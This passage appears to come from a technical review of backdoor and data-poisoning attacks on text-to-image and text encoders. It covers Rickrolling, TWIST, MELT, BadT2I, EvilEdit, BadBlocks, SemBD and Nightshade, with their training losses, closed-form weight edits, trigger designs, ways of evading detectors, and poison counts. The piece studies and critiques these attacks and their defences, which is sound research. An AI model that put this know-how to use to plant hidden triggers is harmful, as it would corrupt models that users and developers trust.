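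The backdoor also largely survived fine-tuning. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on ordinary captioned images for 500 steps, the success rate fell only from 97.25% to 93.75%.

### Damage near the target

A backdoored text encoder can score well on average and still fail on particular prompts. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) planted a Rickrolling backdoor whose target was a black-and-white style. When they then asked for "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, they got a colour photo.

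They explain this by looking at how far the backdoor moves each prompt's vectors. Let Δ(x) be the difference between the backdoored and clean encoders' vectors for prompt x. For a prompt at a small distance δ from the target x_0,

Δ(x_0 + δ) ≈ Δ(x_0) + J·δ

where J measures how quickly the difference changes around the target. The target itself hardly moves, because training uses it as a fixed anchor. But the encoder has to bend the surrounding space to bring the triggered prompts there, so J is large and nearby prompts shift.

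Chen and Zhu compared 120 trigger-free prompts about the target with 120 neutral ones. The shift, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, was on average 9.4 times larger for prompts about the target when the target was a black-and-white style, 3.2 times larger when it was a blurry style, and 1.5 times larger when it was a dog. Some black-and-white prompts lost about 0.10 in CLIP score, a third of its value, whereas earlier tests on general captions had shown a drop from about 0.30 to 0.28. For the dog, the overall CLIP score did not change significantly (p = 0.83).

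Style backdoors are therefore less stealthy than their average scores suggest. A user who often asks for black-and-white photographs might notice the fault without entering the trigger. A tester could look for it too, but would have to guess which style the attacker had chosen.

### Editing one layer

Li and colleagues' attack, TWIST, replaces the fine-tuning with a calculated edit to a single layer. The idea comes from research on language models, where a small change to one layer can alter a stored fact. TWIST changes a weight matrix W in the text encoder to

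W′ = W + u·vᵀ

where u and v are vectors. This has the same form as a LoRA correction, with both of its matrices reduced to a single column or row. For an input x to that layer, the output becomes

W′·x = W·x + (v·x)·u

The number v·x measures how strongly the input resembles the trigger, and u is the shift that the layer then adds.

The attacker first finds v by putting the trigger word into a range of sentences and averaging the inputs that reach the layer. The attacker then finds u by searching for a shift that makes the encoder's final output for those sentences match a clean encoder's output for the target, with a penalty that keeps the shift small.

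Suppose v has length 1 and points in the direction of the trigger's usual input. An input of length 1 receives the full shift if it points in the same direction as v, a tenth of the shift if its cosine similarity with v is 0.1, and none if it is at right angles to v. Most prompts without the trigger should therefore change very little.

The edit took 25 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, needed no training data and changed 2.36 million weights. It succeeded an average of 91% of the time across four object swaps, such as drawing a cat when the prompt contained "dog", and raised FID by 0.37. Editing a middle layer worked much better than editing one near the encoder's input or output.

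The paper's headline comparison, a gain of 78 percentage points over an attack that edits cross-attention, is less convincing. That attack succeeded only 12.75% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues got 100% from it on the same generator with a different form of trigger. TWIST's average success rate was less than one percentage point higher than Rickrolling's. TWIST's real advantages are that it changes far fewer weights and needs no data.

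Li and colleagues also tested TWIST with ten LoRA add-ons from Civitai. The dog-to-cat backdoor succeeded on average 88% of the time with the five add-ons unrelated to dogs and 64% of the time with the five that concerned dogs. One of the dog add-ons disabled the backdoor completely. An attacker can therefore expect the backdoor to survive much ordinary customisation, but not customisation that retrains the trigger word.

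### Three encoders at once

Newer generators often combine several text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders, CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G, and the language model T5-XXL. Together they have 5.58 billion weights, about 4.8 billion of them in T5-XXL. If an attacker corrupts only one encoder, the others still encode the user's actual prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested whether that protects the model. They trained a Rickrolling backdoor into each encoder separately, with the Cyrillic "о" as the trigger, and then generated images with all seven possible combinations of corrupted and clean encoders that included at least one corrupted one. They distinguished four types of target:

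- A whole-prompt attack discards the user's request and draws a fixed sentence, such as "a white teapot".
- An object attack replaces one object, for example a dog with a cup, and keeps the rest.
- A style attack keeps the scene but renders it as, say, a pencil sketch.
- An action attack changes what happens between two figures, so that a boy who should be pointing at a dog touches it instead.

The number of encoders the attacker had to corrupt depended on the target. For a whole-prompt attack, corrupting both CLIP encoders gave a success rate of 70%, and also corrupting T5-XXL raised it to about 98%. Attacks on only the CLIP encoders probably failed because the clean T5-XXL still passed the original request to the denoising network. For an object attack, corrupting CLIP-G alone was enough.

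Chen and colleagues then repeated the attacks with LoRA add-ons in place of full retraining. They call this method MELT, for Multi-Encoder Lightweight Attacks.

| Target type | Encoders needed | Success with all three fully retrained | Success with MELT on the encoders needed | Weights trained by MELT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
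| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

MELT trained at most about 0.2% as many weights as full retraining of all three encoders. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller, because the attacker still has to run each full encoder during training. FID stayed within 0.6 of the clean model's 24.5.

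Action attacks were the hardest, and corrupting T5-XXL as well did not help. Chen and colleagues suggest that the denoising network determines much of how figures interact, so changing the prompt vectors has less effect.

The encoder that an attacker needs to change to swap objects can differ between generators, and it is not always CLIP-G. Li and colleagues attacked FLUX.1, which combines a CLIP encoder with T5-XXL, by changing only T5-XXL. Dogs became cats in 95% of the images, though FID worsened from 29.5 to 32.8. An extra encoder therefore gives little protection against an object swap.

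### How firm are these numbers?

Chen and colleagues measured the success of the whole-prompt and style attacks on only 50 captions, and they tested three to five targets of each type. With 50 captions, the estimate of a true 70% success rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The rise from 70% to 98% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 76% and 77% is well within sampling error.

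Whole-prompt attacks counted as successful if a model that answers questions about images detected the target. An image with both the teapot and the user's original dog could pass, even though the attack is supposed to replace everything. The 98% score is good evidence that the target appears, but weaker evidence that the original scene disappears. The object and style attacks were scored by classifiers that detected the new object or style, so those scores also don't show how much of the remaining scene survived.

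For object and action attacks, the researchers had ChatGPT write simple prompts such as "a dog on the sofa". Real prompts are often longer and mention several objects, and the attacks may do worse on them.

Rickrolling, TWIST and MELT were tested only on CLIP or T5 encoders, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on generators with other kinds of encoder, such as Lens and Qwen-Image-2.0.

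### How a trigger gets into a prompt

Chen and colleagues describe two ways a trigger could get into a prompt the attacker didn't write. Users often copy prompts from websites, and copying preserves a Cyrillic letter that nobody would notice. Prompt-rewriting tools could also insert the trigger. An attacker who offers both a model and a tool for writing its prompts would control both the backdoor and its trigger.

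Both routes are plausible, but the experiments put the triggers directly into the prompts, so they don't measure how many users would copy such a prompt or how often the trigger would survive their edits. Retyping the prompt on an English keyboard would remove a Cyrillic letter, and a tool that rephrases the whole prompt probably would too.

Letters that are rare in English can be common in other languages, so some users would set off the backdoor by accident. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives the example "a phôto of a dog", where the trigger is the accented letter "ô". Anyone who writes "hôtel" in a French prompt would type the same letter. A Russian speaker would type the Cyrillic "о", another trigger, in almost every sentence.

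If the trigger is an ordinary word, as in TWIST, the attacker doesn't need to place anything in the prompt. But everyone who uses the word sees the result, and users would soon notice a model that draws a cat for every "dog". A common word therefore makes sense mainly when the change is subtle, such as a preference for one brand.

### Does normalising characters solve the problem?

A service can replace look-alike characters with their Latin counterparts before the prompt reaches the encoder. This needs a purpose-built table, because standard Unicode normalisation does not convert the Cyrillic "о" to the Latin "o".

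Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tested such a table together with synonym replacement, partial translation and small random misspellings. The combination cut Rickrolling's success rate from 100% to 0% for both characters they tried. It was less effective against VillanDiffusion, which they trained to respond to words, cutting the success rate from 99% to 28% for one trigger phrase and from 100% to 30% for another.

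They concluded that the changes do little harm to ordinary images, because FID did not get worse. But FID does not measure whether users still get what they asked for. Zhang and colleagues judged that the defence strongly degrades ordinary generation and called it impractical. This criticism applies mainly to the random changes. The table alone should leave nearly all English prompts unchanged, and it removes any look-alike trigger it covers. Its main drawback is for people who write in Cyrillic or Greek, and a service could reduce this problem by converting only words that mix alphabets.

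Normalisation is therefore a simple and complete defence against listed look-alike characters, but it does not stop other triggers. Struppek and colleagues expected that a scan for non-Latin characters would miss emojis and acronyms. Zhang and colleagues used a rare sentence structure as the trigger, so the prompt contains only normal words in normal spelling. Their attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an FID of 20.8 compared with 19.1 for the clean model.

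This trigger is fragile, however. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder to behave normally when someone adds, removes or reorders words. This makes the backdoor harder to detect, but a user who edits a copied prompt, or a service that paraphrases it, may well disable the attack.

A more general defence is to replace the encoder. Stable Diffusion's denoising network was trained with the original CLIP encoder, so a user who distrusts a downloaded copy can restore the original without retraining. This removes every backdoor in the encoder, whatever its trigger, but also any legitimate fine-tuning in the copy. It has no effect on a backdoor in the denoising network.

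## Backdoors in the denoising network

A backdoor in the denoising network survives when a user restores the original text encoder. It also gives the attacker a wider choice of targets than a backdoor in the encoder, which can only trigger images that the clean network can already generate. An attacker who alters the denoising network can train it to produce something new, such as a particular emblem in a particular corner. Researchers have planted word-triggered backdoors in the network by fine-tuning it, by misusing tools that teach it a new concept from a few pictures, and by calculating new weights directly.

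### Fine-tuning against a clean copy

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) presented BadT2I in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. The attack fine-tunes the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and leaves the text encoder unchanged. They tried three kinds of target: a small picture pasted into the image, a swap of one object for another, and a change of style. Their usual trigger was a zero-width space, which the text encoder reads but which is invisible on the screen.

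For the pasted picture, or patch, the attacker puts it in the top left corner of the training images and adds the trigger to their captions. The network then trains on these pairs with the ordinary loss:

L_patch = E ‖ε_θ(z'_t, t, c_tr) − ε‖²

Here z'_t is the noisy latent of an image with the patch, and c_tr stands for the vectors of its triggered caption. This loss alone could teach the network to draw the patch for other prompts too. Zhai and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the clean network, ε̂, as a teacher, and penalise any departure from it on ordinary images and captions:

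L_reg = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

The total loss is λ·L_patch + (1−λ)·L_reg, with λ = 0.5. Rickrolling trains a text encoder in much the same way, except that the student learns to match the teacher's prompt vectors instead of its noise predictions.

The object swap needs no altered pictures. To turn dogs into cats, the attacker collects real photographs of cats. The teacher receives a noisy cat photograph with its true caption, say "a cat on a sofa". The student receives the same noisy photograph with the trigger and the caption "a dog on a sofa", and has to make the same prediction:

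L_object = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_tr,dog) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_cat)‖²

The regularising loss uses photographs of dogs with ordinary captions, so that captions about dogs still produce dogs when the trigger is absent. Zhai and colleagues used 250 captioned images of each animal. For a style backdoor, the student is given a triggered caption and trained to match the teacher's prediction for the same caption with, for example, "black and white photo" added.

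The patch attack took 2,000 training steps, which ran within two hours on four A100 graphics cards. The other two attacks took 8,000 steps each. Success rates were 88.5% to 98.8% for three patches, 65.8% for changing dogs into cats, 73.0% for changing motorbikes into bicycles, and 60.1% to 75.7% for three styles. FID stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model. A single model could also hold one backdoor of each kind, with almost the same success rates.

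"Easily backdoored" is therefore accurate for patches but overstated for objects and styles. Other researchers later ran BadT2I with object targets and measured success rates of only about 50%. Where the object swap did work, the network had learned more than a word substitution. When Zhai and colleagues typed the trigger with "puppy", a word absent from the backdoor training, the model drew a kitten.

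BadT2I has no poison rate in the usual sense, because λ sets the balance between backdoor and normal behaviour. Zhai and colleagues varied the poison rate only for a version of the patch attack without the regularising loss. That version had a worse FID than the full method at every rate and reproduced the patch less accurately. The full method needs a teacher model and a special loss, so the attacker has to run the training, even though the paper's title describes the attack as "data poisoning".

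Triggers made of common words can activate a backdoor unintentionally. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion", the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of its words. They fixed this by adding parts of the phrase, and the whole phrase in the wrong position, to the captions in the regularising loss. The backdoor then responded only to the complete phrase at the start of a prompt.

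The backdoor also survived 10,000 steps of further training on ordinary captioned images. But it disappeared quickly when the new captions began with the trigger, and faded slowly when the trigger appeared at random positions. A defender who knows the trigger can therefore remove the backdoor with little extra training, but finding the trigger is harder.

### Binding a word to a few pictures

Personalisation methods teach a generator to draw a specific subject, such as a user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. The two best-known methods store the new concept in different places.

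Textual Inversion adds a new token to the text encoder's dictionary and searches for a vector v to go with it:

v* = argmin over v: E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v)) − ε‖²

The latents z_t come from the user's photographs, and c(v) is the encoded prompt when the new token has the vector v. The denoising network does not change. The search finds a vector from which the network can already generate something like the dog in the photographs.

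DreamBooth uses existing tokens, typically a rare identifier followed by a general class, as in "[V] dog". It keeps their vectors fixed and fine-tunes the denoising network until the phrase produces the right animal.

*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that gives a personalization method photographs that don't match the prompt. If the prompt says "[V] car" and the four to six photographs show a dog, the model learns to draw a dog for "[V] car". The attacker doesn't need a new loss function or a large dataset.

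Textual Inversion worked much better than DreamBooth. Across two triggers and five kinds of target object, it succeeded at least 99% of the time, while DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44% to 100%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the network in DreamBooth already connects the word "car" with cars. Teaching it that "[V] car" means a dog gives the phrase two conflicting meanings, so the model sometimes draws a car and sometimes a dog.

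The DreamBooth attack also made the models much worse at generating ordinary objects. When Huang and colleagues prompted the backdoored models for an ordinary backpack, a classifier recognised one in only 9% of the images on average, compared with 98% for the clean model. For a fridge, the rate fell from 94% to 6%. The models attacked through Textual Inversion performed as well as the clean one. Huang and colleagues describe no equivalent of BadT2I's regularising loss, so an attacker who added one could probably do less damage with DreamBooth.

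They say the attack can target one specific object and may need only a single picture of it. Their measurements support neither claim well. The classifier only had to decide whether an image looked more like a dog or a car, for example, so an image of any dog counted as a success. To test how many pictures the attack needs, they always trained on six images and varied how many showed the dog. When one or two of the six did, the attack succeeded at most 2% of the time. They did not report a test with one dog picture alone.

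The more successful attack is strictly a backdoor in the text encoder, because Textual Inversion stores its new token there. A user can remove the backdoor by restoring the original encoder and dictionary. The token can look harmless, because an attacker can register "beautiful car" as a single new entry while "beautiful" and "car" keep their usual meanings. Huang and colleagues think defenders would struggle to find such an entry among tens of thousands. This seems too pessimistic for a generator with a public encoder, because comparing its dictionary with the original reveals every added entry.

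### Solving for the weights

In Stable Diffusion, a prompt influences the denoising network only through cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the prompt's vectors c by two weight matrices to get its keys and values, K = W_k·c and V = W_v·c. If W_k and W_v map the trigger's vector to the target's key and value, the network generates the target.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, calculate matrices that do this without any training. For each matrix W, they look for the W* that minimises

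‖W*·c_tr − W·c_ta‖² + λ·‖W* − W‖²

where c_tr is the trigger's vector and c_ta the target's. The first term makes the new matrix do to the trigger what the old one did to the target. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. Statisticians call this a ridge regression, and it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to W* to zero gives

(W*·c_tr − W·c_ta)·c_trᵀ + λ(W* − W) = 0

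Collecting the terms with W* on one side gives

W*·(c_tr·c_trᵀ + λI) = W·c_ta·c_trᵀ + λW

and so

W* = (W·c_ta·c_trᵀ + λW)·(c_tr·c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. If the trigger and target have several tokens, c_tr and c_ta become matrices with one column per token, and the formula stays the same.

In a two-dimensional example with W = I, the trigger (1, 0), the target (0, 1) and λ = 0.1, the first bracket is a matrix with rows (0.1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The second has rows (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and its inverse has rows (0.91, 0) and (0, 10). Their product W* has rows (0.09, 0) and (0.91, 1). It maps the trigger (1, 0) to about (0.09, 0.91), which is almost the target, and still maps (0, 1) to itself.

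For a single trigger vector, the solution can also be written as a correction to the old matrix, and this shows what happens to other words. For any vector x,

W*·x = W·x + [c_tr·x / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)]·W·(c_ta − c_tr)

TWIST makes the same kind of edit to a layer of the text encoder. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the shift towards the target that a word receives. In the example, the trigger receives 1/1.1, or 91%. A word whose vector is at right angles to the trigger's receives nothing, but a related word with the vector (0.6, 0.8) receives 0.6/1.1, or 55%, and would come out badly distorted.

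The problem is worst when the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat", because "cat" on its own should still produce a cat. Wang and colleagues therefore protect the individual words of the phrase. For each protected vector c_p, they add a term ‖W*·c_p − W·c_p‖² to the quantity they minimise, and the minimisation still has an exact solution. Protecting (0.6, 0.8) in the example cuts its share of the shift from 55% to 7%, while the trigger still receives 87%. However, (0, 1), which was unaffected before, now moves to about (0.56, 0.44). This side effect is hard to avoid with only two dimensions, but Stable Diffusion 1.5's prompt vectors have 768 numbers each, which leaves much more room to change the trigger without affecting other vectors.

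Wang and colleagues compared EvilEdit with earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target. The clean model's FID was 16.16.

| Attack | Success rate | FID | Time | Training samples | Weights changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rickrolling | 98.4% | 17.11 | 64 seconds | 635,561 captions | 123 million |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 16.52 | 12.2 hours | 500 | 860 million |
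| Personalisation | 69.8% | 21.06 | 144 seconds | 6 | 860 million |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 16.29 | 1 second | none | 19.2 million |

EvilEdit clearly requires fewer resources than other backdoor attacks. Its perfect success rate is less certain, because it was measured on 1,000 images generated from one prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat". EvilEdit is also the cross-attention attack that usually failed in Li and colleagues' comparison with TWIST, so its success evidently depends on the trigger and the prompts.

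The edit can add several backdoors to one model. With five, the average success rate was still 99.5%, although each one made ordinary images differ more from the clean model's. If the target is a particular picture instead of a word, the attacker first runs Textual Inversion to find a vector for it, which took about five minutes. The backdoor also resists fine-tuning, but it is unclear how well, because Wang and colleagues give the success rate after 1,500 steps as up to 90% in one place and up to 80% in another.

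A later attack of the same type, *REDEditing* (2025), also transfers attributes related to the target concept and adds a constraint to protect unrelated knowledge.

### Training only a few blocks

A fine-tuning attack doesn't have to change the whole network either. Stable Diffusion's denoising network shrinks the latent through one series of blocks, then enlarges it through another, the upsampling blocks. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) train only selected layers in the upsampling blocks, which amount to 18 million of the model's 1,066 million weights, about as many as EvilEdit changes.

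The attack needed 5.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 18.5 GB for BadT2I, and one pass through 20,000 samples took 1.4 hours instead of 7.5. A 12 GB consumer card was enough to run it. The same comparison lists 3.2 hours for Rickrolling, which is hard to reconcile with the 100 seconds that Struppek and colleagues needed or the 64 seconds that Wang and colleagues measured. The reported saving over attacks on the text encoder is therefore not credible, though the saving over full fine-tuning is.

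Wu and colleagues reported success rates above 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0. On version 1.5, FID rose by about 4%, from 17.98 to 18.78, whereas training the whole denoising network at the same poison rate raised it by 73%. BadT2I also trains the whole network but barely changed FID in Zhai and colleagues' tests, so the 73% rise was probably due more to the lack of a regularising loss than to the number of weights trained.

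They also found that training more blocks did not make the backdoor stronger, and that training only one type of layer within a block was not enough to plant it. *STEDiff*, a paper on the same kind of attack, likewise describes backdoor training as redundant in both space and time. However, training so few weights limits what the backdoored model can generate. At poison rates below 10%, the model still produced the target but struggled to render it at high resolution.

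BadBlocks uses the usual fixed triggers, such as a look-alike letter or the phrase "zebra apple", but it is harder to detect than earlier attacks with T2IShield, which inspects cross-attention maps. In many backdoored models, the trigger makes the maps of all the words in a prompt look alike. BadBlocks leaves most cross-attention layers unchanged, so their normal maps dilute the abnormal ones when T2IShield averages them. Across five triggers, T2IShield's detection rate fell from 94–97% to 9–11%.

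This protects the attacker only from detectors that look for that sign. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, instead measure how much the network's noise prediction changes from one denoising step to the next. The prediction changes smoothly for ordinary prompts but jumps at certain steps when a backdoor is active.

### A meaning instead of a word

All these backdoors depend on a fixed string of characters. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, criticise earlier attacks for relying on unnatural prompts that people cannot easily read. Defenders can also search for a fixed string, and a user who rewords the prompt may remove it by accident.

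*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemBD, an attack triggered by a prompt's meaning. The trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it. This works because the text encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, and the key and value matrices of cross-attention preserve much of that similarity.

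The attack changes the same matrices as EvilEdit but finds the new values in 800 steps of training. The attacker writes 11 versions of the trigger sentence, c_1 to c_11, and minimises

L_backdoor = Σ over i: α_k·‖W_k*·c_i − W_k·c_ta‖² + α_v·‖W_v*·c_i − W_v·c_ta‖²

where α_k and α_v are the weights given to keys and values. A second loss requires fragments of the trigger sentences to produce the same keys and values as in the clean model, so that only the complete meaning sets off the backdoor. The fragments have the same role as EvilEdit's protected words.

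Chen and colleagues tested SemBD with 100 new sentences that GPT-5 had written to express the same meaning, and all of them triggered the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, the average success rate was 99.9% on that model and 99.6% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. FID was slightly better than the clean model's (23.83 against 24.49), but the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 26.4 to 25.3 on a scale up to 100, so the images matched their prompts slightly less well.

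A trigger based on meaning has no exact boundary, however, so incomplete prompts can also set off the backdoor. Without the second loss, about 80% of them did. With it, the overall rate fell to 3.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% on Stable Diffusion XL, but some kinds of incomplete prompt still triggered the backdoor much more often.

| What the prompt lacks | False triggers, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | False triggers, Stable Diffusion XL |
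| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Everything (unrelated prompt) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the larger model, more than a third of the prompts without the cat could still set off a backdoor meant for a cat chasing a butterfly. More users will therefore notice something odd, but the attacker doesn't have to insert a strange character into anyone's prompt, because people will type the trigger in their own words. Normalising characters does nothing against such a trigger, and paraphrasing the prompt should do little.

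SemBD was also hard to detect. Three detectors flagged between 2% and 26% of the triggered prompts. They flagged between 5% and 19% of prompts on an unmodified model, so most of these results are close to the false-alarm rate. The version of T2IShield that Wu and colleagues used had a false-alarm rate of 11.4% in these tests, which suggests that its 9% to 11% detection rate on BadBlocks was no better than chance.

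SemBD's success against T2IShield comes mostly from its choice of target rather than its semantic trigger. The target is a scene with several related objects, which spreads the network's attention across the image. When Chen and colleagues kept the semantic trigger but switched to a target with a single object, the two versions of T2IShield caught 98% and 100% of the triggered prompts.

### Newer generators

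BadT2I, the personalisation attacks, EvilEdit, BadBlocks and SemBD were all demonstrated on Stable Diffusion models with a U-Net. Many current generators use a diffusion transformer instead, and there is little direct evidence about backdoors in that component. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues described Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as largely unexplored in backdoor research. Their MELT attack corrupted the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 but left the diffusion transformer unchanged. TWIST also left the diffusion transformer unchanged when Li and colleagues tested it on FLUX.1.

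BadT2I's method should be the easiest to transfer. Its object and style attacks only require a student model to match a teacher's prediction, which can be a direction from image to noise just as well as the noise itself. Misusing personalisation should also remain possible wherever users can fine-tune a model on their own pictures. Neither expectation is an estimate of success rates.

EvilEdit and SemBD would be harder to adapt to Stable Diffusion 3. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt vectors, so the attacker can compute the trigger's vector once and use it everywhere. Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image tokens together, and the text vectors change from block to block, partly in response to the image. The calculation would still hold for the first block, but later blocks have no single fixed trigger vector. Wang and colleagues say that EvilEdit can be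 applied to any text-to-image diffusion model because it edits cross-attention layers, but some of these models have no separate cross-attention layers. BadBlocks would need a new choice of layers, since a standard diffusion transformer has no upsampling blocks.

Autoregressive generators don't use a denoising network at all. They turn an image into a sequence of tokens x_1, x_2, … and predict each from the ones before it, so that the probability of the whole image is

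p(x) = Π over i: p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Some newer models produce text and images in this way with one shared network. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) demonstrates backdoors in both image-only and combined models, and describes this as the first known demonstration. Backdoors are therefore a threat beyond diffusion models, although the formulas for noise prediction and cross-attention editing do not carry over.

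Image editors take a picture as well as an instruction, so a trigger can go in either. *TrojanEdit* (2024) puts triggers in both and reports a success rate above 90%, with less harm to normal editing than a trigger in only one. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) uses an existing watermarking model to hide the trigger in the source picture. One branch of the training teaches the editor to produce the target when the watermark is present, and the other preserves its normal behaviour on clean pictures. The backdoor still worked after parts of the picture were erased or the file was compressed as a JPEG, so a trigger in a picture can survive at least some such handling in this kind of editor. BadDiffusion's tests on tiny, intact images had left that question open.

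*BadVideo* (2025) plants a backdoor in a text-to-video model and argues that the redundant information in a video gives attackers room to hide the target, which a single image lacks. *BadAction* (2026) attacks interactive generators, which produce a video piece by piece while the user steers. Its trigger is a sequence of the user's control actions rather than part of the prompt.

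## Poisoned training images

Someone who can only publish pictures has much less power than the attackers described so far, and has to hope that a developer collects and keeps them. Several experiments suggest that a few hundred bad images can affect a model even among hundreds of millions, although the results depend heavily on how much clean data the researchers used.

### Few pictures per concept

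Traditional poisoning attacks typically needed to alter close to 20% of a training set. For LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures from the web, that would be 120 million pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, pointed out that if an attacker wants to corrupt only the word "dog", the poisoned pictures compete only with those that teach the model about dogs. They found that over 92% of concepts in LAION-Aesthetic each appear in less than 0.04% of the captioned pictures, or fewer than 240,000, a property they call concept sparsity.

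A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that n clean pictures with dog captions show dogs, and that the attacker adds m pictures that teach the model to draw cats for the same captions. A generator that reproduced its training data exactly would draw a cat with probability

m / (n + m)

This formula does not include the size of the whole dataset. With n = 240,000, the attacker needs 240,000 pictures to corrupt half of the outputs. That is still a lot, but it is 500 times fewer than 120 million.

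### Wrong captions and altered pictures

The crude way to poison a model's concept of "dog" is to publish photographs of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 such pictures to corrupt one concept. Anyone who looks at one can see that the caption doesn't match the picture, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on attacks at a later training stage, notes that this mismatch makes such examples easier to detect and filter.

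Nightshade's pictures match their captions. The attacker starts with a real photograph x of a dog and a caption that is clearly about a dog. They then have an image generator draw a typical cat, x_a, and compute a perturbation δ that solves

minimise over δ: Dist(F(x + δ), F(x_a)), with a limit on the visible change

where F is an image encoder like the one in the target model. To a person, x + δ is still a dog. But a latent diffusion model trains on the encoder's output, not on the pixels, and that output now resembles a cat's. The denoising network therefore learns to connect captions about dogs with the latents of cats.

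Nightshade's images are also more potent than mislabelled photographs, because they affect the model's weights more consistently. Ordinary cat photographs differ in breed, pose and background, so part of each one's effect is irrelevant to the attack. If 100 training examples each push the weights one unit in the same direction, the total push is 100 units. If the directions are random, it is only about 10. Mislabelled photographs fall somewhere in between, and Nightshade aligns the pushes more closely by using typical cats and focused captions. On Stable Diffusion XL, 50 to 100 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt a concept.

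The attacker needs a suitable encoder to compute the perturbation. Many developers reuse a public encoder, which makes the right one easier to guess. Shan and colleagues reported that their pictures also affected models other than the one they were computed for. But in a later paper, *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), an overlapping team (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues) expected such pictures to have little effect on other models.

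### How many clean pictures were there?

Shan and colleagues got the figure of 50 to 100 by taking a Stable Diffusion XL model that was already trained and continuing its training on 100,000 clean images plus the poisoned ones. If a concept appears in 0.04% of the clean images, only about 40 of them show it, so 100 poisoned pictures would outnumber the clean images of that concept by more than two to one. The figure therefore does not mean that 100 poisoned pictures among 600 million would corrupt a new model.

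The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker can overwrite a concept when a developer updates a model on a fairly small new dataset, as developers often do. It is weaker evidence about training from scratch, where the model is trained on every clean picture of a dog alongside the poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues found that an attacker needs more poisoned pictures when there is more clean data related to the concept.

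Wu and colleagues trained one model from scratch, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, on about 500,000 pairs. These included 500 poisoned pictures for each of 25 concepts. When they prompted the model for a poisoned concept, 97% of the images did not show it. Each concept's poison made up 0.1% of the data, about the same share as 100 pictures in 100,000. However, the whole dataset was less than a thousandth of the size of LAION-Aesthetic, so the result doesn't show what 100 or 500 pictures would do at full scale.

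### Damage beyond the chosen word

Poisoning a model's training images for "dog" also damages its output for "puppy" and other related words. The text encoder gives related words similar vectors, so training that changes the network's response to one word also changes its response to the others. Shan and colleagues found that the effect weakens as the distance between the words' vectors grows. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) reports the same kind of spread and identifies conceptual similarity as an important cause.

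The spread of poisoning to related prompts helps an attacker who wants to spoil a model's images of dogs, because users cannot avoid the damage by choosing a synonym. But it makes a planted behaviour harder to hide, because users with unrelated aims will notice it.

Attacks on many concepts at once can ruin the whole model. After Shan and colleagues attacked about 250 concepts, Stable Diffusion XL largely failed even on prompts that did not mention any of them. At 100 pictures per concept, 250 concepts take 25,000 poisoned pictures. If the other 100,000 pictures are clean, that is 20% of the data, the same share that traditional attacks needed. Concept sparsity lets an attacker corrupt one word with few pictures, but it gives little help to an attacker who wants to corrupt the whole model.

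### Logos without a trigger

An attacker can also add something to the images a model generates without tying it to any word. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) first tested this with a toy, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the toy but had captions that never mentioned it. Afterwards the toy appeared in every image generated, including a campfire scene. Because no word in the captions accounted for the toy, the model had learned it as a feature of pictures in general.

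One attack inserts a company's logo into training images. An automated program trains an image generator on the logo, finds a place in each picture where it would fit naturally, such as the front of a backpack, and paints it there in the picture's style. The captions stay the same. The attacker then uploads the images to a dataset-sharing site and waits for someone to fine-tune a model on them.

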